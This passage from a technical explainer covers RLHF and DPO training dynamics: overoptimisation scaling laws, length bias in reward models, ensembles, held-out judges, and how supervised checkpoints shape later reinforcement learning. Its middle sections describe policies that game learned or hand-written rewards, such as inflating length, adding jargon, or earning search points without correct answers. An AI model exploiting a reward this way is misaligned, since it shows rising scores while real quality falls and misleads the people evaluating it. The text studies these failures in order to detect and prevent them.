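DPO avoids many of these problems by training directly on comparisons. Because the best policy under the KL penalty is a reweighted reference model, DPO can calculate the reward implied by any policy, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt:

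implied reward = β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's score, then trains the policy with the loss normally used to train a reward model. The constant cancels because the formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards.

Training with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons removes the value model, the estimated advantages and the probability ratio between successive policies. It doesn't need a second program to generate responses during training, so rounding errors from such a program cannot affect the update. Because the data is fixed, a bad update also doesn't corrupt the next batch. According to Haque and colleagues, researchers often choose DPO or supervised fine-tuning for small models because they consider PPO unstable at that scale. However, DPO has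 no separate reward score for engineers to examine when something goes wrong.

Negative updates are also a danger in DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability falls by 10 nats for the preferred response and by 30 for the rejected one. The gap in implied reward rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less probable. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the comparison, which may be worse than both. Deng and colleagues' account of GRPO collapse builds on earlier research into this effect in DPO.

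With a fixed dataset, DPO also cannot discover and correct the new mistakes that a changing policy makes. The lack of a reward model was a further disadvantage in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, where DPO did somewhat better than offline RLHF but worse than their online method.

Teams can restore on-policy data by generating new responses and collecting new comparisons between rounds of DPO. A damaged policy can then produce poor training data again. But numerical mismatch should matter less than in PPO or GRPO, because DPO's loss does not require the responses to come from the current policy. Online DPO can therefore avoid some of the instability of reinforcement learning, but it still needs new judgements.

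## When the reward score rises and quality falls

Training can be stable and still make the policy worse. As the policy's responses move away from those the reward model learned from, a mismatch called distribution shift, the reward scores become less reliable. The reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, but these errors don't cancel out, because training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer. The reward score can then keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, a problem known as overoptimisation.

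### How optimisation amplifies a rare error

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that has three possible responses to a prompt. Two have a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards. The score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the feature. If the feature is 1 for the third response and 0 for the other two, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

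The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty as the penalty gets weaker.

| Penalty weight | Average score | Average quality | Probability of the flawed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

Mild optimisation helps because it mainly moves probability from the second response to the first. Stronger optimisation moves probability to the third. A test of the reward model on the original policy's responses could easily miss the flaw, which affects only one response in 50.

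*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so this error is harmless. Random noise alone doesn't explain a decline in quality either, according to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so the score exaggerates the improvement but quality still rises. Quality usually falls only when the errors get worse as training changes the policy. For example, longer answers may always be better in the reward model's training data, and the model may apply the same rule to lengths at which it no longer holds.

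### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation extensively. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a simulated annotator to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, and tracked the simulated annotator's score as the "true" reward.

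This formula fitted the results:

true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is not the KL penalty weight. The true reward starts at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the simulated annotator's scores.

The true reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. The following values are for α = 1 and β = 0.3:

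| KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.59 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 200 | 14.1 | 2.90 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 2.03 |
| 786 | 28.0 | 0 |

Whatever the constants, the policy loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

The formula for best-of-n selection was d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose it using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning was not tested as strictly, and it probably fails very close to the starting policy. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be applied to the other.

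### Reward model size and the number of comparisons

With larger reward models, the true reward peaked at a higher KL divergence and reached a higher value. In the reinforcement learning runs, α could be held constant across sizes, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. The peak is sensitive to β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 to 403 nats and raises the best true reward from 3.1 to 5.0.

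Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher level and improved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More comparisons also reduced overoptimisation, though the constants changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons didn't solve this. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655.

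Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a clearer account of the effect of more data. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and no policy can improve on the reference model by more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. At best, the policy can pick the best of those, and the maximum of many random draws grows very slowly with their number. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

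If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 37%, and the useful KL divergence rises from about 7 to 13 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter simulated annotator. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

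The experiments tested best-of-n and a reweighting of existing responses, but not PPO, so the 13-nat figure should not be used as a limit for PPO. The theorem also assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the results of earlier comparisons, so it does not cover methods such as information-directed exploration.

### The preference for longer responses

Response length is the best-documented feature that reward models overvalue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data. They grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the score improved within each group.

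| | General questions (WebGPT) | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | People | Website votes | Synthetic |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the checkpoint, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the checkpoint, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

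A reward based only on length therefore did about as well as a reward model. The win rates come from a simulated judge that may favour long answers, but that bias doesn't explain the whole result. On general questions, picking the longest of eight responses from the checkpoint gave answers averaging 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The policy trained on length alone gave shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and had a win rate of 56%.

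The length bias was hard to remove from the reward model. On general questions, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, and it agreed with 61.5% of the human choices. Balancing the lengths in the training data nearly removed the correlation, but agreement fell to 52.6%, close to chance.

More recent reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard model trained on a newer dataset. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found weaker rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37, including in models trained to avoid length bias. Some correlation is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

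Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, saw average responses grow from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens when they used GRPO and a reward model to train Qwen3-8B. Subtracting a length penalty from the score made the policy shorten its responses at the expense of quality. They instead multiplied the score by

1 / (1 + c × length ÷ average length)

where c is a constant and the average covers responses to the same prompt. If c is 0.1, a response of twice the average length needs a score about 9% higher than an average-length one to earn the same reward. This kept responses at 1,178 tokens, while the score on Arena-Hard, a test with an AI judge, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The method needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a smaller number would reward length.

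A badly designed length penalty can do more harm than the problem it was meant to fix. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths with verifiable rewards and a bonus for short correct answers. Adding a length-based penalty to wrong answers, with a weight of just 0.01, reduced accuracy from 88.8% to 65.8%. With the bonus alone, one run finished at 84.4%, but another collapsed to 59.6%.

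Correcting one bias may leave others for the policy to exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two length corrections that reduced the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. Reward models can also favor features other than length. The one in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

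### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, used seven penalty weights, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

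For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, it often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent overoptimisation.

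Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and only two labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is the same whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives each 1% and the remaining 98% to the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets leave far more responses unjudged.

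### Why the training score cannot show when to stop

An operator who sees only the reward score cannot tell whether the policy has passed its peak quality, because the score rises both before and after the peak. Gao and colleagues could predict the true reward but could not find a satisfactory formula for the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar problem in their DPO experiments, where neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was strongly related to the win rate.

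*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions using a search tool. Its reward was the sum of five parts: correctness, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, this had fallen to 19.9%, but the training score was about 0.50 and the answers still appeared well supported by the retrieved text.

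The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the limit on response length and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The underlying problem was that the agent could earn points for good search behaviour without answering correctly. Verma fixed this by counting those points only when the answer was right. The reward was hand-written, so this case is not direct evidence about learned reward models, but the problem of a misleading training score is the same.

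A flat reward score is also not a reliable reason to stop training, because in Verma's runs the training metrics lagged the model's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with different penalties had about the same true reward at any given KL divergence. A penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

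Singhal and colleagues' results suggest a larger benefit from the KL penalty. When they used length as the only reward in the conversation task, the policy won 64% of comparisons with the penalty and 51% without it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because they didn't test whether stopping the unpenalised run sooner would have worked as well. Too strong a penalty can also reduce quality. On general questions, raising the penalty's weight from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average response from 230 to 120 tokens, but the new policy won only 45% of comparisons with the original PPO policy.

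Quality can fall even when KL divergence stays low, because a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the responses were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Training software often records KL divergence per token, and a per-token value of 0.007 would amount to about 2 nats over a 300-token response. An operator therefore needs to know whether the software reports KL divergence per token or per response before setting a limit.

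Early stopping can work without finding the exact peak, but it is safer to stop somewhat early than late. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under their formula, stopping after half the ideal number of steps would keep about 85% of the possible gain, while training for twice the ideal number would keep only 61%. The same reasoning favours a slightly strong KL penalty over a slightly weak one, but a team still has to compare several weights because the right value depends on the reward model's scale and quality.

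### Reward model ensembles

Researchers can score each response with an ensemble of reward models, hoping that the scores will differ on unfamiliar responses. For example, three reward models might give an ordinary response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, but an unfamiliar one 0, 3.5 and 4.0. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine such scores.

| Rule | Ordinary response | Strange response |
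|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | 0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The strange response still wins when the scores are averaged, but it loses under the two cautious rules. These rules can also reject a new response that really is better, because the reward models' scores may differ for that response too.

An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles are more robust to reward hacking when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they are different fine-tuned versions of one model. Even then, all members share some errors. If they all overrate long answers, they will agree on the wrong score and the cautious rules will not detect a problem.

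Few teams can afford separate pretraining runs just to build reward models. Running the ensemble also takes more memory, since five frozen reward models with 7 billion parameters each together need about 70 GB, compared with 14 GB for one. The same 2026 paper on reward uncertainty proposes a single model that predicts a range of possible scores. This could use fewer resources, but the model would still need to estimate its own uncertainty accurately.

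### Held-out judges

The most direct way to detect overoptimisation is to have a judge that was not used in training compare the policy with earlier versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements alongside adversarial prompts and safety tests. Small samples are not enough to choose between checkpoints. Verma calculates that a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 36 examples and 4.4 points with 500. Collecting 500 human judgements for each of 20 checkpoints would take 10,000 judgements that could instead be used to train a better reward model.

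An AI judge makes frequent checks practical, but if it is biased toward long answers in the same way as the reward model, its scores will rise steadily as responses get longer. Comparing responses of similar length can expose this bias, and people can check the few checkpoints that the AI judge rates highest. Choosing among 20 checkpoints exploits a judge's errors far less than thousands of training updates would, so an imperfect judge can be useful for deciding when to stop even if it would be a poor training reward.

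A held-out judge can identify a better checkpoint, but it doesn't fix the reward model. Fixing it requires new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining brings diminishing gains.

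## Why the supervised checkpoint limits the result

RLHF makes some of the supervised checkpoint's responses more likely and others less likely. A good response that the checkpoint almost never writes will usually stay rare, because the policy learns directly only from responses that it samples and the KL penalty keeps its probabilities close to the checkpoint's. This is true even if the reward model scores every response correctly. The checkpoint with the highest score is not always the best one to start from. In experiments on maths, the share of problems that a checkpoint could solve at least once in many attempts was usually a better guide than its score.

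### The best policy under the KL penalty

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, reduce most post-training to the same KL-penalised objective that RLHF uses. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sums cover every possible response y. Here r(y) is the reward for a response, and π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model, which is usually the supervised checkpoint. The best policy follows in three steps:

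1. Write each reward as β log exp(r(y)/β). The two sums then combine into −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
2. Add up π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and call the total Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper set of probabilities, π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. The objective now equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π and π* are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

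Wu and colleagues' proof about exploration relies on this reweighting. Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The table compares a checkpoint that writes the best response 1% of the time with one that writes it 0.01% of the time.

| Response | Reward | Checkpoint 1 | Best policy from checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Best policy from checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
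| A | 0 | 60% | 32% | 60% | 36% |
| B | 1 | 39% | 57% | 39.99% | 64% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 11% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Average reward | | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The two checkpoints have almost the same average reward, but their best policies differ much more. Response C becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to B in both cases, which makes little difference if C starts with a probability of 0.01%. C would then need a reward of about 9.7 instead of 3 to reach 50%.

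A weaker penalty would help in theory. With β at 0.25, the probability of response C would rise from 0.01% to 42%, but the risk of overoptimisation would also rise.

### The limit from sampling

PPO and GRPO move towards the best policy by sampling responses. If the policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, a response with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of 0.01% has a 0.16% chance. The policy would have to generate about 69 responses for an even chance of producing the first at least once, and about 6,900 for the second.

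Removing the KL penalty does not remove this limit, because the policy still cannot learn directly from a response it never samples. However, training on similar prompts may indirectly make that response more likely before the policy has ever sampled it, and a reward model's graded scores can reward partial improvements.

The checkpoint usually limits the reward model too, because it supplies many of the responses that annotators compare. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. If annotators ranked nine of the checkpoint's responses to each of that many prompts, a type of response with a probability of 1% would appear in about 2,900 rankings. A type with a probability of 0.01% would appear in about 30, so the reward model would have few examples to learn from if the policy later began producing it. Teams also often start the reward model from the checkpoint's own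 weights, so it may inherit some of the checkpoint's weaknesses.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to wait for the policy to produce a rare response, because the example is already in the training data. Jiang and colleagues show that its gradient equals that of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(y) for the example response, where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes it, and zero for every other response. If that probability were 0.01%, the policy would write the response about once in 10,000 attempts and earn a reward of 10,000 when it did. Supervised fine-tuning gives the same average update from a single example.

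Several methods use examples in this way during reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues describe ReLIFT, which alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on the hardest questions, and BREAD, which starts some responses from the opening of an expert's solution. Suppose a solution has four steps and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the whole solution 0.01% of the time, but 1% of the time if it were given the first two steps.

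### How rare a success can be

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested the sampling limit with an artificial task on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. A program checked every step, and only a fully correct solution earned a reward.

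Qu gave three small models different supervised examples and then trained every resulting checkpoint with the same GRPO settings. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved new problems before and after GRPO.

| Supervised examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined problems | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
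| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly. Yet none of them solved any of the 150 new problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts per problem, and reinforcement learning did not help the two Qwen models. After training on a hundred examples of combined problems, both Qwen models solved some, which gave reinforcement learning correct answers to reward.

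Gemma improved without such examples. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, according to its logs, which implies a success rate of at least 0.005%. A model can therefore sometimes improve from a very low success rate. All the problems required the same skill, so a lucky success on one string could help with many others. A rare response that suits only one prompt would not help with other prompts in this way.

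These models were small and trained with a pass-or-fail reward, so the results show that the limit exists but not how severe it is in ordinary RLHF.

### Training without supervised fine-tuning

In the 2023 study that produced PPO-max, Zheng and colleagues tested the checkpoint's importance directly by leaving out the supervised stage, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. PPO severely damaged the pretrained model's ability to write, and its responses scored lower than those of the policy that began with supervised fine-tuning on a million examples. The reward model had started from a pretrained model, so it had no supervised starting point whose removal could explain the failure. The value model's starting point mattered little, since training converged to similar results whether it began as a copy of the reward model or of the supervised checkpoint.

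Zheng and colleagues concluded that RLHF requires a supervised policy. Their result is direct evidence from human preferences, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model that is now several years old.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, found a similar failure when they trained models to use tools that need fewer permissions. For example, a model should check an appointment with a tool that reads only the calendar, not one that can also open emails and files. The main reward was 1 for completing a task with low-permission tools and −1 for using a high-permission tool too early.

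When Yang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward quickly fell to nearly zero and stayed there. When they fine-tuned the model on 1,994 example interactions before applying GRPO, the reward rose almost to its maximum. They suggest that without these examples the model struggled to write valid tool calls and keep track of a task over several turns.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the starting point, had already been through post-training, although Yang and colleagues call it a raw pretrained model. The experiment therefore shows the value of task examples, not of supervised fine-tuning in general. The reward also fell during training instead of staying low, so unstable updates may have contributed.

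Extra supervised training is less useful if the model can already do the task. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a text-and-image model to solve geometry problems. Before training, it solved 29.3% of the test problems. GRPO alone raised this to 49.4%, while supervised training on written maths followed by GRPO raised it to 48.9%. The supervised stage also did lasting damage to the model's other abilities. On MMMU-Pro, a test of many subjects, the model scored 28.6% after GRPO alone and 19.6% after both stages.

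Reinforcement learning can even work directly on a pretrained model. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues, who applied it to checkpoints saved partway through pretraining and saw substantial gains in reasoning, even from relatively early ones. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths with and without a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Most of the supervised datasets led to a final score no better than reinforcement learning alone, and some led to a much worse one. Only a set of the longest worked solutions and a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short ones improved the score.

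These successes were possible because the pretrained models could already solve some of the problems. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PriFT* for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base on five maths tests. On average, 30% of the model's attempts were correct, and it solved 66% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO therefore had correct answers to reinforce from the start. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 worked solutions lowered these figures to 23% and 55%, so the supervised stage can leave a policy with fewer successes to reinforce.

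What a model learned in pretraining also affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning. Qu cites research by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that models improved less under the same reinforcement learning if they did not already check their work, backtrack, set subgoals or reason backwards from a goal. Further pretraining on text with many examples of these behaviours made later gains much larger.

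Maths problems also make direct training easier because a program can check the final answer however the model writes the rest. In chat, the reward depends on the whole response, and a pretrained model may continue a question instead of answering it. Most of its first responses could then be too unlike those in the comparisons for the reward model to score reliably. The success of direct training on maths is therefore weak evidence that RLHF for chat can skip the supervised stage.

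### Whether a better supervised score predicts a better final model

Different teams often handle supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuning team usually tries to hand over the checkpoint with the highest score. Kang and colleagues tested whether starting from that checkpoint produces the best final model. They trained hundreds of models on maths with verifiable rewards, using more than a million GPU hours.

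The researchers used Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral NeMo (12 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). The supervised data consisted of worked solutions, and they varied the number of solutions, their length and the number of epochs (passes over the data). They then applied GRPO at least four times to the result of each recipe, with 16 responses per problem. The scores below are averages over seven maths tests.

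These runs had no KL penalty in their objective, so the formula for the best policy under that penalty does not apply to them. They depended on the checkpoint because it affected what the policy could sample and how training changed the policy.

In one Llama 3 setting, the supervised scores explained only 43% of the variation in the final scores. Kang and colleagues identified several ways in which a supervised score could mislead:

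- **Too many epochs.** Mistral NeMo's supervised score kept rising for four epochs, but its final score stopped improving after two. Eight epochs gave a better supervised score than two but a worse final model, despite taking four times as much compute.
- **Too little variety.** On a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3 scored 5% lower after supervised training on varied examples than after training on repeated ones. After reinforcement learning, it scored 5.94% higher.
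- **Only short solutions.** These raised the supervised score quickly, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote. But the final models were worse than those trained on solutions of random lengths.

For the same amount of supervised training, two epochs on half the examples still usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The best number of epochs was therefore more than the minimum, but it was not the number that gave the highest supervised score.

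### Better predictors of the final score

Two checkpoints with the same average score can differ in how many problems GRPO can learn from. Suppose one checkpoint solves each problem in 30% of its attempts, while another always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 30%, but GRPO can learn from every problem with the first checkpoint and from none with the second, because the second checkpoint's responses to any given problem all earn the same reward.

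The two checkpoints differ in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. The first checkpoint's pass@64 would be almost 100%, and the second's would be 30%.

Kang and colleagues generated more than 64 responses per problem to estimate pass@64 more precisely. If c of n responses are correct, the estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If 4 of 256 responses are correct, the average score is 1.6%, but pass@64 is about 69%. The measure is therefore sensitive to rare successes that barely affect the average.

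The other predictor was the loss on held-out worked solutions. This loss rose with too many epochs, even while the supervised score was still improving. This is probably because the score depends only on the final answer, whereas the loss also rises when a model becomes too confident in particular ways of writing a solution.

To compare the predictors, Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half the checkpoints and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. The table gives the average R² over 100 random splits. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line's predictions were no better than using the average score for every checkpoint.

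| What varied | Model | Checkpoints | Supervised score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo | 10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 | 17 | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo | 12 | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Both alternatives predicted the final score better than the supervised score did. Held-out loss was unsuitable for comparing different sets of training examples, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data.

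The project trained hundreds of models, but each row depends on only 10 to 17 checkpoints, and some estimates varied widely between splits. The R² for Mistral NeMo's supervised score was 0.29, with a reported error of 0.38. The ranking of the predictors is more reliable than the exact figures. Qwen3 is missing from the table because its final scores differed too little between checkpoints.

### Choosing a checkpoint

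Kang and colleagues recommend a procedure that needs little or no reinforcement learning:

1. Discard any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.
2. Rank the remaining checkpoints by pass@64 and choose the highest.
3. To forecast the final score itself, run reinforcement learning on a few checkpoints and fit a line to the results.

A few trial runs can be enough for a forecast. When the researchers fitted the line to only three Llama 3 checkpoints trained on different examples, pass@64 predicted the results for the others with an R² of 0.89, compared with 0.40 for the supervised score.

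Generating at least 64 responses to every test problem takes a lot of compute, but reinforcement learning takes far more. Each run took up to five days on eight GPUs (960 GPU hours), and the researchers repeated it at least four times for each recipe. Short trial runs are not a safe alternative, because the policy that improves fastest at first may not finish with the highest score.

This procedure is harder to use for RLHF, where most responses are neither correct nor incorrect. A team could instead generate 64 responses to each prompt and measure the quality of the best one. A held-out judge should choose that response, because the reward model might choose one that it mistakenly scored highly.

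### Keeping the checkpoint varied

Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent supervised fine-tuning from making the policy too certain. Their method, proximal supervised fine-tuning, uses PPO's clip. Once the probability of an example's token has risen 28% above its value in a recent copy of the policy, the update stops raising it. Training replaces the copy every few updates, so the policy can still change a lot over a full run. When the copy never changed, the policy learned much less.

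Entropy fell sharply after each epoch of standard fine-tuning but changed smoothly with the new method. The table shows average scores on six maths tests before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Model | Supervised method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Standard | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Proximal | 47.0 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Standard | 36.8 | 40.5 |
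| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Proximal | 35.9 | 41.8 |

For both models, the checkpoint with the lower score led to the better final policy, but only by about one point. The choice of checkpoint had a much larger effect on other abilities. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, standard fine-tuning reduced Llama's score from 78.1 to 33.5. Reinforcement learning on maths, whose reward did not measure instruction following, did not repair the loss and left the score at 31.9. With the proximal method, the score was 69.8 before reinforcement learning and 71.0 after it.

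Wang and colleagues instead reduced the influence of tokens that were unlikely under the original model, before fine-tuning. One version of their method, PriFT-prob, weights each token by the probability the original model assigned to it. Another, PriFT-mass, ignores a token if the original model assigned more than half of its probability to more likely tokens. An earlier method, DFT, also weights tokens by probability, but it takes the probabilities from the model being trained. Tokens that are already likely therefore receive larger updates, which make them even more likely.

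The next table shows how these methods affected Qwen3-8B-Base on five maths tests. Each pair of figures gives the percentage before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised method | Average score | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.2 → 42.7 | 55.0 → 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 → 39.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 → 46.2 | 63.8 → 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 → 47.7 | 65.6 → 67.6 |

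The DFT checkpoint began 13 points ahead of the standard one and finished 3 points behind. But with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT kept its lead. PriFT produced the highest average score for both models.

The DFT result suggests that teams may also need to examine how pass@k grows with k instead of relying on a single value. Before reinforcement learning, the DFT checkpoint had a slightly higher pass@16 than the standard checkpoint, yet it gained far less. On another model, Wang and colleagues found that DFT's pass@k levelled off sooner as k increased, so a larger k might have revealed the problem.

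Zhu and colleagues also tested their method on preference data, which is closer to RLHF. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. DPO raised the standard checkpoint's Arena-Hard score from 17.9 to 26.5 and the proximal checkpoint's score from 11.4 to 36.4. Doubling the amount of proximal training raised the score before DPO to 17.4 but lowered the final score to 30.2.

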